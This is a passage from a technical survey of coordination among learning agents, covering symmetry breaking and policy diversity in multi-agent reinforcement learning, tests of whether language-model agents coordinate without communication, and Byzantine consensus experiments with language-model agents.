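Separately trained agents often learn different policies, which lowers their reward when they need to match. In other tasks, a team earns its reward only if its members do different things. Giving every agent the same policy in these tasks removes the risk of disagreement but limits how much reward the team can earn.

### The exclusive-or game

In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyse the exclusive-or game, in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. Both receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The game has two optimal joint policies, one in which agent 1 chooses action 1 and agent 2 chooses action 2, and one in which they do the reverse.

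Suppose both agents in the exclusive-or game follow one policy that chooses action 1 with probability $\alpha$. Their actions differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is never more than 1/2, so no shared policy is optimal. The best shared policy chooses each action with equal probability, and a policy that always picks the same action gets no reward. The 3-by-3 game also has two optimal joint policies, but in each of them both players follow the same policy, so they only need to know which one.

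Agents with separate policies can earn the full reward of 1. Fu and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-based learning can find an optimum, but which one can depend heavily on the initial policies. Different pairs of agents can therefore learn different conventions. If half of all pairs learn each convention, two agents from different pairs will succeed together half the time, no more often than if each chose at random.

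Some training methods fail even with separate policies. Value decomposition, a popular family of methods, learns a score for each of an agent's own actions, and the best joint actions must be those in which every agent takes its highest-scoring action. No such scores exist for this game. If agent 1's score is higher for action 1, the method rules out the optimal arrangement in which agent 1 chooses action 2. If each agent's two scores are equal, the method rates all four combinations as equally good.

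### Larger teams

The loss from sharing a policy can grow exponentially with team size. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) consider an even number $n$ of agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if everyone in the first half chooses 0 and everyone in the second half chooses 1, or the reverse. Otherwise it earns nothing.

If all the agents choose 0 with the same probability $\theta$, each of the two rewarded arrangements has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$. The expected reward is

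$$J(\theta) = 2\,\bigl[\theta(1-\theta)\bigr]^{n/2} \;\le\; 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

because $\theta(1-\theta)$ is highest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. A shared policy therefore earns at most 1/8 with four agents and 1/512 with ten, while separate policies can earn 1.

The bound falls this fast because the reward depends on which agents choose 0. If any even split were enough, four agents tossing coins would succeed 3/8 of the time, and ten would succeed about a quarter of the time.

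Training agents with separate policies takes some care, because updating them all at once can make the team do worse. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents earn 2 if exactly one of them chooses action 1, 0 if neither does, and −1 if both do. Suppose each currently chooses action 0 with probability 0.7. Each agent would then do better by switching to action 1, which earns 1.1 on average, than to action 0, which earns 0.6. If both switch to action 1 at once, they earn −1, the worst possible result. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2's best choice is action 0, and they earn 2. Zhong and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, in random order. They prove that, in an idealised version of this method, the team's return never falls and the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

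### What breaks the symmetry

Computer scientists found the same problem decades earlier. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors in a symmetric ring cannot elect exactly one of themselves as leader. Suppose they all start in the same state and work in rounds. In the first round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. This repeats in every later round, so if one processor declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

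Identical agents can act differently only if something distinguishes them:

- Labels are the simplest solution. If the agents in the exclusive-or game know that they are agent 1 and agent 2, the single policy "choose the action with your number" earns 1.
- Different observations can do the same job. Two robots in different places can follow the rule "if you are on the left, go left" and move apart.
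- Private randomness works if the agents get more than one attempt. They can toss coins until their actions differ and then keep those actions, which costs them one failed round on average.
- A shared signal helps only if it tells the agents different things, or if they already differ in some other way. If both see the same coin toss, they still have the same input, and a shared policy still earns at most 1/2. A traffic light works because it shows red to one road and green to the other.

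Agents with labels still need a convention. Another developer could write the policy "choose the action that is not your number", which also earns 1 when both agents use it. If the two agents follow different rules, they always choose the same action and earn nothing.

### When one policy is enough

Sharing a policy costs nothing in some tasks, because the agents' observations already distinguish them. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, define a class of such tasks. A homogeneous Markov game meets three conditions:

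- All agents have the same set of actions, and the state consists of one local state per agent, such as its position and speed. All the local states come from the same set.
- The agents are interchangeable. If they swap local states and actions, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards swap in the same way.
- Each agent observes the full state from its own point of view, for example with the positions of the others relative to itself. If the agents swap places, their observations swap too.

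The theorem states that the best shared policy based on these observations achieves as much reward as the best joint policy of any kind. One example is a navigation task in which several agents have to cover as many landmarks as there are agents.

If a joint action is best for one arrangement of the agents and two agents swap places, swapping their actions gives a best joint action for the new arrangement. The right action therefore depends on an agent's place rather than its identity, so one policy can choose the action for whichever agent is there.

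This reasoning fails when two agents are in the same local state, because their observations are then identical too. The two-agent exclusive-or game, where this happens, meets all three conditions as Chen and colleagues state them, but a shared policy achieves only half the optimum. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that agents in identical local states never have to act differently. In the navigation task, this matters when all the agents start at the same point, but hardly at all when they start at random positions, because two of them will almost never coincide.

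In homogeneous games, agents can average their policies as well as their value estimates during training. Chen and colleagues prove that the agents then converge to one common policy, if their value estimates are linear in the parameters and some standard assumptions hold. This policy is a stationary point, which may not be optimal. In a small test, averaging the policies made learning slightly faster.

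### Measuring differences in behaviour

Researchers who train separate policies need a way to tell how different these policies have become. Because networks with different weights can behave identically, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare the agents' action probabilities instead of their weights. For a set $O$ of observations that the agents meet in the task, the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

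$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\bigr).$$

$W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is the distance between their means. System neural diversity is the average of $d(i,j)$ over all pairs of agents.

In one of the paper's tasks, four agents turn a rowboat, two from each side. They don't know which side they are on. Pushing forwards on the left turns the boat the opposite way from pushing forwards on the right. Forces range from −1 to 1, so the best policies for the two sides are always 2 apart. Four of the six pairs of agents sit on opposite sides. The agents in each of the other two pairs share a side and should behave identically, so averaging over all six pairs gives an ideal diversity of (4 × 2)/6, or about 1.33.

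Teams held at this value learned best. Teams held at 0.5 or 2 did worse, and teams with no constraint reached a similar solution more slowly. Agents that shared one network and received a label also did worse, although the label is in principle all they need. The paper suggests that the network had trouble switching sharply between two opposite roles.

The measure compares what agents would do given the same observation. Two robots that follow the same rule from different positions therefore have zero diversity, even if they move in opposite directions.

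### One goal, one behaviour

The same paper reports a direct test of whether agents with the same goal learn the same policy. Four agents with separate networks moved across a plane, and each earned reward for approaching its assigned goal. Diversity was high when each agent had a different goal. It fell as more agents shared a goal, and was close to zero when all four had the same one. The teams earned the same reward in every version. When all the agents had the same goal, a single shared network reached the same performance with less training.

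This supports the claim that one goal leads to one policy, but in an easy case. Each agent earned reward for its own progress, and presumably the best policy was to head straight for the goal, with few equally good alternatives. The agents didn't have to choose among several ways to coordinate.

In a later experiment, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) forced agents to differ. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they built each policy as the sum of a part that all agents share and an individual part, then rescaled the individual parts so that the team's diversity matched a target. When two agents had to reach the same goal, reward fell and training became less stable as the target rose from 0 to 1. At low targets, the agents behaved alike near the goal and differed elsewhere, where differing did less harm. At a target of 1, only one agent reached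 the goal.

The agents with no constraint also learned to reach the goal, but their diversity kept varying during training. They learned more slowly than teams whose diversity was held at 0 or 0.1.

The result reversed when the two agents had different goals. Both agents saw both goals, but their observations didn't show which one was theirs. Agents with identical policies went to the midpoint between the goals, and reward rose with diversity. But a diversity target of 1.5 made training unstable, because it prevented the agents from acting alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

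### Teams that gain from diversity

In one task from the same study, four agents start at one point and share a reward for eating four pieces of food around them. Agents with identical policies moved as a group from one piece to the next because they started with the same observation. Agents with unconstrained separate policies spread out, but two of them sometimes chased the same piece. When the researchers forced the policies to differ more, each agent learned to go straight to a different piece.

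In a game of tag, two chasers with separate policies learned to behave much like chasers with a shared policy, and both ran straight at their target. Doubling their diversity nearly doubled their reward, because one began to cut off escape routes while the other chased. Separate policies don't guarantee that agents will find a useful division of labour, even if one exists.

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) then applied the method to simulated soccer. Physically identical players shared one reward and trained against a hand-written opponent that grew stronger over time. A score of 1 means the learning team scored in every match. In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with controlled diversity reached about 1 and teams with identical policies reached 0.75. With kicking, controlled diversity again worked best,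 while teams with unconstrained policies became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. The researchers ran three seeds per setting.

The best diverse team won 50.6 per cent of 10,000 matches against the best team of identical players, and some of the rest may have been draws. One of the diverse players had become a goalkeeper. It stayed near its own goal and would have headed there even if it had started in any teammate's position.

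According to the paper, a goalkeeper cannot emerge in a team with identical policies. But the players see the ball, their teammates and their opponents, so one shared policy could include the rule "stay back if you are the closest to our goal". The game seems close to a homogeneous Markov game, in which agents can in principle share a policy without performing worse. Diverse teams probably have an advantage because training doesn't find a good enough shared policy, even though a shared policy could represent different roles.

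Another experiment in the paper fits this reading. When the players had different bodies, the shared policy apparently assigned roles based on their starting positions. It stopped doing so when the researchers changed the line-up, while players with diverse policies kept their roles.

Agents' behaviour can also stay diverse when diversity no longer earns them more reward. In one task, two joined robots of different sizes had to pass through two gaps. When one gap narrowed, robots with separate policies learned to send the larger robot through the larger gap. After the gap widened again, they earned the same reward as robots with a shared policy, but their diversity stayed high. When the gap narrowed a second time, the robots with separate policies lost no reward, while those with a shared policy again succeeded only about half the time.

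### Which rewards favour specialists

These experiments showed that diversity helps in some tasks and hurts in others, but gave no general rule. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derive one from how individual efforts combine into the team's reward.

Each of $N$ agents divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. For each task, an inner function $T$ combines the agents' efforts into a score, and an outer function $U$ then combines the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the agents can earn when they may divide their effort differently, minus the best they can earn when all must divide it the same way.

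Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the sum of the squares of the efforts the two agents put into it, and the reward is the sum of the square roots of the two scores. If both agents divide their effort equally, each task scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the reward is about 1.41. The reward is the same for any other division, as long as both agents use it. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the reward is 2.

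Squaring favours concentrated effort, since one agent giving a full unit contributes more than two giving half a unit each. The square root favours balance between tasks. A function is Schur-convex if, for a fixed total, its value never falls as the total becomes more concentrated, and Schur-concave if its value never falls as the total becomes more evenly spread.

Amir and colleagues prove that specialists do strictly better than identical agents if the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task's score. The only exception is when every best plan for identical agents puts all their effort into one task. The proof starts with a best plan for identical agents that uses several tasks, then reassigns the effort so that as few agents as possible supply each task's total, which stays the same. No task's score falls and at least one rises, so the team's reward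 rises.

If the inner function is Schur-concave, diversity brings no gain, because agents can always replace their individual efforts on each task with the average without lowering any score. Diversity also brings no gain if the scores always add up to the same total and the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, because the best plan is then to put all effort into one task, which identical agents can do.

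The paper tested these predictions by training teams of four agents, with either separate or shared networks, on four tasks. The table gives the predicted gain from diversity and, in brackets, the gain after training.

| Score of a task | Team's reward | Agents can split their effort | Each agent picks one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest score | 0.75 (0.69) | 1 (1.00) |
| Highest effort | Average score | 0.75 (0.72) | 0.75 (0.75) |
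| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.25) |
| Six other combinations | | 0 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0 (0.00) |

The exclusive-or game is a case of the first row, with two agents, two tasks and no splitting of effort. The agents earn 1 if they choose different tasks, which covers both, and 0 if they choose the same one. (The theory compares only fixed allocations, so it leaves out the 1/2 they would earn on average by tossing coins.) The food task resembles the second row, because each piece of food needs only one agent and the reward is the number of pieces collected. When there is only one goal, the agents have nothing to specialise in.

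The predictions also held in tasks where agents had to move. When two agents had to reach two goals, only the first two reward rules in the table produced a clear gain, of 0.21 and 0.12. In a game of tag with two chasers and two targets, the three rules with a predicted gain produced gains of 3.47, 0.37 and 1.68, and every other rule produced less than 0.01.

In a larger game with eight chasers and three targets, separate networks outperformed a shared one by 1.24 and 0.11 points under the two rules with a predicted gain, but did worse by 0.2 to 3.7 points under three control rules. Separate networks learn more slowly, and the theory describes only the best that agents could do. It also covers only single allocations of effort, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the dynamics of an environment change the result.

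Amir and colleagues also varied how much the agents could observe. As agents with a shared network became able to sense more of each other, they began to act differently from one another, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared.

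## Language model agents that decide without communicating

The agents in the last two sections learned each task by playing it many times. A language model can play a game it has never practised from a description of the rules. Different models have also learned from much of the same human text, and when they cannot communicate, this shared background is the most likely source of agreement.

Two papers from November 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions about whether language model agents can coordinate without communicating. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models fail to coordinate in very small games. Chirra and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first paper, found that newer models write programs that cooperate well with programs they have not been paired with before.

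### Why copies differ and different models agree

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a small piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances of one model with the same prompt therefore have the same policy but can still act differently. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software takes the most probable token. Hayler and colleagues used zero for most of their tests, but they note that most leading models still vary their answers at zero.

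Two instances rarely have the same prompt. One may play Alice and the other Bob, one may get the rules in English and the other in German, and their earlier messages may differ. These differences can change an instance's action without changing its goal.

Different models can agree because some options stand out to anyone with the same background. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. In the 3-by-3 game, for example, two players who both choose the lowest-numbered of the best actions will match. A method like Other-Play deliberately ignores such labels, whereas a language model reads them.

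### How alike models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One model's answers to the same prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

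Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined answers from 43 models in the original project. About 90 per cent of the answers compared time to a river and 3 per cent to weaving, and many other metaphors appeared rarely. In a new sample from 15 other models, 85 per cent of the answers that used a single metaphor used the river. Two such answers picked at random would both be about rivers 72 per cent of the time, although nobody had asked the models to match.

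The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which are close to 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. So the models repeat one another's ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither paper compares the models with people, who also often describe time as a river.

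Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated what answers say from how they say it. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers from two different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers picked at random across all prompts and models. If $N$ is 1, a different model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model.

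The models say similar things in different words. For overall meaning, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so $N$ was about 0.91. $N$ was only 0.34 for one measure of shared wording, and about 0.1 for how the models open and close their answers.

Qiu and colleagues also tracked five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The overall meaning of different models' answers became more similar, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison showed the opposite. Model sizes varied between years and most of the models were small, so the trend may not hold for the largest models.

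Models also make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between independent experts. But in a game that rewards matching, shared mistakes do no harm and may help.

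### A cat, a dog and a light

None of these measurements involves a partner. Two models that both describe time as a river may still interpret a light differently. Hayler and colleagues tested this with their Cat and Dog game, which is the signalling game from the section on unique optima, but with different payoffs. Alice can again signal which animal she sees by turning a light on or leaving it off, with no loss of points, or end the game for 1 point. Removing a wall to show Bob the animal now subtracts 5 points. Bob still gains or loses 10 points by guessing, and adds 0.5 if he declines. Removing the wall therefore earns a net 5 points without any code. Using the light is better for Alice only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read it correctly.

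The models were told that they would play with independent partners and should try to do well with them. Pairs of different models still scored well below 5 on average. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but reasoned that turning the light on usually corresponds to the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and wrote that "the natural convention" was for the light to mean dog, as a kind of warning, and it did not consider declining to guess.

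Hayler and colleagues also had models write a program for both roles instead of choosing each move. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog when the halves for the two roles come from the same program, from separate runs of one model, and from different models.

| Model | Same program | Another run of the same model | A different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
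| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each wrote programs that were compatible across all or nearly all of its own runs, but both did badly when paired with other models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote incompatible codes in different runs. The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, so its exact numbers mean little.

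Many programs relied on alphabetical or numerical order, which can be applied in more than one way. Some listed "on" before "off" and paired "on" with the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with "off". A German description would reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

### Playing with an identical copy

The forum essay from the first section suggests that an AI could predict a similar AI by consulting its own reasoning. This should be easiest for copies of the same model. Hayler and colleagues tested this idea by adding an instruction that the other player was an identical instance of the same language model. A model with a settled interpretation of the light could then use the light to earn 10.

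Instead, coordination got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases. With the new instruction, it did so in about 5 per cent and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so the best he can do is decline to guess and take 0.5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, but with the new instruction their rate fell to about half when they saw a dog. They also guessed more often as Bob.

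The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but their behavior as Alice was incompatible with their behavior as Bob. Having the same weights could not help, because the weights did not contain a consistent code for both roles.

Changes in wording that didn't affect the payoffs also changed the models' choices. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was a red or blue light than when it was a light that was on or off. Qwen3-14B ended the game more often as Alice, and even more often when the rules were in German.

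Better reasoning had mixed results, even though the safe choice takes only a little arithmetic to find. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often ended in the conclusion that the partner would use the same code. Claude Opus 5, a newer and stronger model, never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74 per cent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 6 to 11 per cent of cases at any effort level, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

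### When names help and when they mislead

Focal points worked well in some of the other games. In one, each player holds a card, and the first player can use an action to signal their card to the second. Two ways of pairing cards with actions can earn the maximum of 10, and a safe action earns 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all of them paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. A method that ignores labels would have chosen the safe action and earned 8.

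In another version of the game, the payoffs leave only one best code, which pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. The average between different models was only 6.5, even though a single best code should make the game easier, because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. Players split in the same way when they had to choose between a lever worth 1.01 and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff. A focal point can therefore draw agents away from a solution they would otherwise share.

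Models did best where the game rewarded ordinary human interpretation. In Hint-Guess, a player shows one of their own cards to indicate a target card in their partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target and works only by elimination. In 94 per cent of the hardest cases and all of the easier ones, four models from different companies gave the hint that people would give. When models had to write programs to play this game, they resorted to sorting the cards, and the programs coordinated poorly.

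### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to every agent's prompt. It serves the same purpose as an agreement to train with Other-Play. The text instructs the agent to check whether a different but equivalent signalling code would work just as well, or whether the players could swap roles, and to avoid the action if so. It does not define what the light means.

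This was enough in Cat and Dog, where all 16 pairings of four models scored 5 in each of their five games. Replacing the text with worked examples of good coordination in other games did not produce reliable results.

The text makes agents too cautious when a convention would earn them more. In a ten-round version of the game, two GPT-5.2 players averaged 83 points by working out a code as they played. With the text, they made the safe choice every round and scored 50. In the card game where nearly all models had used an alphabetical code, the text lowered the average score between different models from 9.5 to 7.1. That is below the 8 that the safe choice earns, presumably because some programs stopped using the code and others kept it.

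An automatic search found a text, shorter than the handwritten one, with an instruction to prefer actions that are reasonable "under several plausible partner interpretations". The shorter text improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results more than the handwritten one did, and it led to modest gains when programs from different models played together.

### Programs that models write and test

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent had two hours to write a program for both players, try it in a simulator and improve it. Each agent was told to aim for the best score with independently written partners, but it could test its program only by pairing it with itself. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt, and the agents had no access to the internet or to one another's work. The finished programs ran without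 a language model during the games.

The table gives average scores for the two strongest models in the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, the cooking game in which conventional training produced large gaps between runs.

| Kitchen | Claude Fable 5.1, own partner | Claude Fable 5.1, another run | GPT-6 Astra, own partner | GPT-6 Astra, another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 200 | 196 | 198 | 191 |
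| Demo Cook, wide | 212 | 203 | 213 | 211 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 134 | 134 | 138 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 158 | 130 | 152 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 174 | 172 | 161 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 231 | 218 | 214 | 177 |

Switching to partners from other runs usually changed the score little, but in the last kitchen it reduced Claude Opus 5's score from 209 to 120. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and in every kitchen they scored higher than the best earlier results for agents from separate runs of a single method. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, formed the most successful pair.

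The models may have read about these kitchens during training. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked them to name and draw the six layouts. GPT-6 Astra could not name one, and no model drew a layout exactly. The programs also worked well together in two new kitchens the researchers designed. More general knowledge, such as how cooks usually divide work, may still have helped all the models in the same way. The experiments cannot separate its effect from that of reasoning.

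Chirra and colleagues then changed only the goal, asking the agents to maximise the score with their own partner. Stronger models scored higher, but their scores also dropped more when they were paired with partners from other runs. When the goal was to do well with strangers, stronger models did better at that too. More capable agents are thus better at reaching whichever goal they have, but they do not converge on a common policy simply by being more capable. With the self-play goal, all the agents had the same objective and task, yet greater ability made their policies differ more.

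### The same policy, or one that adapts

High scores between runs show that the programs are compatible, but not that they are the same. In some kitchens, the cooks can infer what to do from the task. In Demo Cook, only one cook sees the recipe, but both can see the pot. In the programs Chirra and colleagues describe, the informed cook puts in the first ingredient and the other adds more of it. The cooks need no code for the ingredient, because adding it is already part of making the dish. In Grounded Coordination, pressing a button shows both cooks the recipe for a small penalty, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog.

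The Test-time kitchens have no such button, so one cook has to signal the recipe with an arbitrary code, and the programs use different codes. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, the informed cook stands on the left and faces left for the first recipe, and stands on the right and faces right for the second. Another program, for a different Test-time kitchen, places markers on counters and tries another pattern if the partner leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or adds the wrong ingredient.

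Receivers adapt as well. In the program that signals by standing left or right, the receiving cook starts with 17 hypotheses about what its partner's behaviour means, including that it means nothing, and updates their probabilities after each delivery. In some programs by GPT-6 Astra, both sides adapt. The sender remembers how the cook responded to each signal, and the cook treats a changed signal in the middle of a dish as a correction.

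These agents have converged on a way of finding a convention, though they don't start with the same one. The trained Bobs of Ni and colleagues failed to learn this method. It takes time to work because a program needs a few deliveries to discover what its partner's signals mean.

Results differ in Hanabi because the programs have to interpret hints. Agents trained with strong entropy regularisation score 24.4 with partners from other runs, more than any of the coding agents, but only 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. These agents learn nearly the same policy as one another, but that policy is unfamiliar to players with the same goal who learned elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1's programs score 19.5 with one another and 14.9 with the bot. Given a written description of the conventions, the model wrote programs that scored 20.3 with the bot, close to the 21.1 that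 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

### Why the two papers disagree

Part of the difference comes from the models used. Hayler and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.2 and others of its generation, while the best results of Chirra and colleagues come from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models also did much worse in the newer study. Chirra and colleagues also had models write a program in one go, without tools or tests, as in the older study. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat the strongest conventionally trained agents in nine of ten tasks when paired across runs.

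Testing explains another part, improving scores between runs in 25 of 30 comparisons with programs written in one go. In the simple Test-time kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 69 to 155 and GPT-6 Astra from 119 to 155, though a much weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 26 to 8. Self-play cannot directly reveal a clash of conventions, but a capable agent can get around this. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several partners that used other codes, found that some of them could not read its signals, and changed its program to switch codes when the partner seemed to be misreading them, though one of the partners remained incompatible.

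Performance also depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both papers, rarely makes the safe choice in Cat and Dog, yet its programs do well in kitchens where partners can learn from each other's mistakes. Players can't adapt in Cat and Dog because it ends after one signal and one guess. But more rounds alone were not enough for the older models. In the ten-round version, programs from different models averaged 25 points, half of what they could have earned by making the safe choice every time.

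Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on Cat and Dog. A program playing that game can learn nothing from its partner before the game ends, so the agent writing it would have to recognise in advance that the light has no agreed meaning and have the program give up some reward to remove the wall.

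## Language model agents that talk before they decide

The agents in the previous section had to guess what their partners would do. Agents that can send messages first could settle on any of several good options, as long as they all pick the same one. Experiments seem to contradict each other, with some groups of language model agents failing to agree even when agreement is their only goal and others agreeing without being asked to.

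### Agreement when some agents are faulty

Computer scientists usually define agreement by three conditions. Every honest agent eventually decides, all honest agents decide on the same value, and the value is valid, which often means that an honest agent started with it. Without the last condition, agents could solve the problem by always deciding on zero. The conditions must hold even if some agents crash, make errors or lie, and the honest agents don't know which ones do.

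Averaging does not meet this standard. If the agents keep averaging the numbers they receive, one faulty agent that reports 50 in every round eventually pulls all the others to 50, wherever they started. A faulty agent can also report different values to different agents, so that each calculates a different average.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that if $B$ agents may be faulty, agreement can be guaranteed only in groups of at least $3B + 1$. Suppose Alice and Bob are honest and Carol is faulty. Carol tells Alice that her value is 1 and tells Bob that it is 2. When Alice and Bob tell each other what Carol said, Alice can't tell whether Carol or Bob lied. If Bob were the liar, Carol would be honest and Alice would have to record 1 as Carol's value, so she must record 1 here too. By the same reasoning, Bob records 2, so they disagree,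 and more rounds of messages don't help.

With a fourth, honest agent, Dave, the group can use majorities. If Carol tells Alice and Dave 1 and tells Bob 2, each of the three passes this on, and each ends up with two reports of 1 and one of 2. They all record 1. If Carol gives three different values, nobody finds a majority and they all record the same default. Either way, the honest agents end up with identical lists, and any fixed rule for choosing from the list gives them the same decision. (If agents can sign messages in a way that others cannot forge, the limit disappears, because Alice would see Carol's signature on both values.)

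*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) later described the faulty agents as traitorous generals in a Byzantine army, and researchers still call such agents Byzantine.

### A game with one integer

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement without a set procedure. Each agent starts with a random integer from 0 to 50, and no number is worth more than another. In every round it sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeed if they all hold the same number and one of them started with it.

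Even without faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 games succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of games and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although none of them were malicious. Most failed games ran out of time before the agents agreed.

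The agents could solve this version of the game with a simple rule: each proposes its starting number in the first round, adopts the lowest proposal in the second, and then votes to stop. They had a common goal, honest partners and the same messages, but no common rule for choosing among equally good numbers. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing, which gives little guidance when all the proposals differ.

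Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones. A single faulty agent made success collapse, again mostly because the group stalled and rarely because it agreed on an invalid number. These faulty agents were weaker than the classical kind because they had to send everyone the same message. The group was still large enough for guaranteed agreement with up to three of them, but was one agent too small with four. With four, all eight honest agents also had to vote to stop before the game could end.

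The study covers only one kind of attack and two small models from one family, so it is weak evidence of how today's leading models would perform.

### A filter that restores agreement

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used a similar game with 15 honest agents and an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. There was no vote, and the honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Some faulty agents pushed towards 0 and others towards 50.

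In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven faulty ones, but the prompted agents often failed well below that limit. In one set of tests, with ten games per setting, they agreed in 70 per cent of games with no faulty agents, 10 per cent with two and 30 per cent with four. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists.

Anand and Pappas then put a classical filter between the messages and the language model. It goes back to Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, who studied agents that only need to end up with nearly the same number. For $B$ faulty agents, each honest agent does the following in every round:

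1. Collect the numbers from all agents and sort them.
2. Drop the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest.
3. Choose the next number on the basis of those that remain. The classical algorithm uses a fixed formula for this step, whereas here the language model makes the choice.

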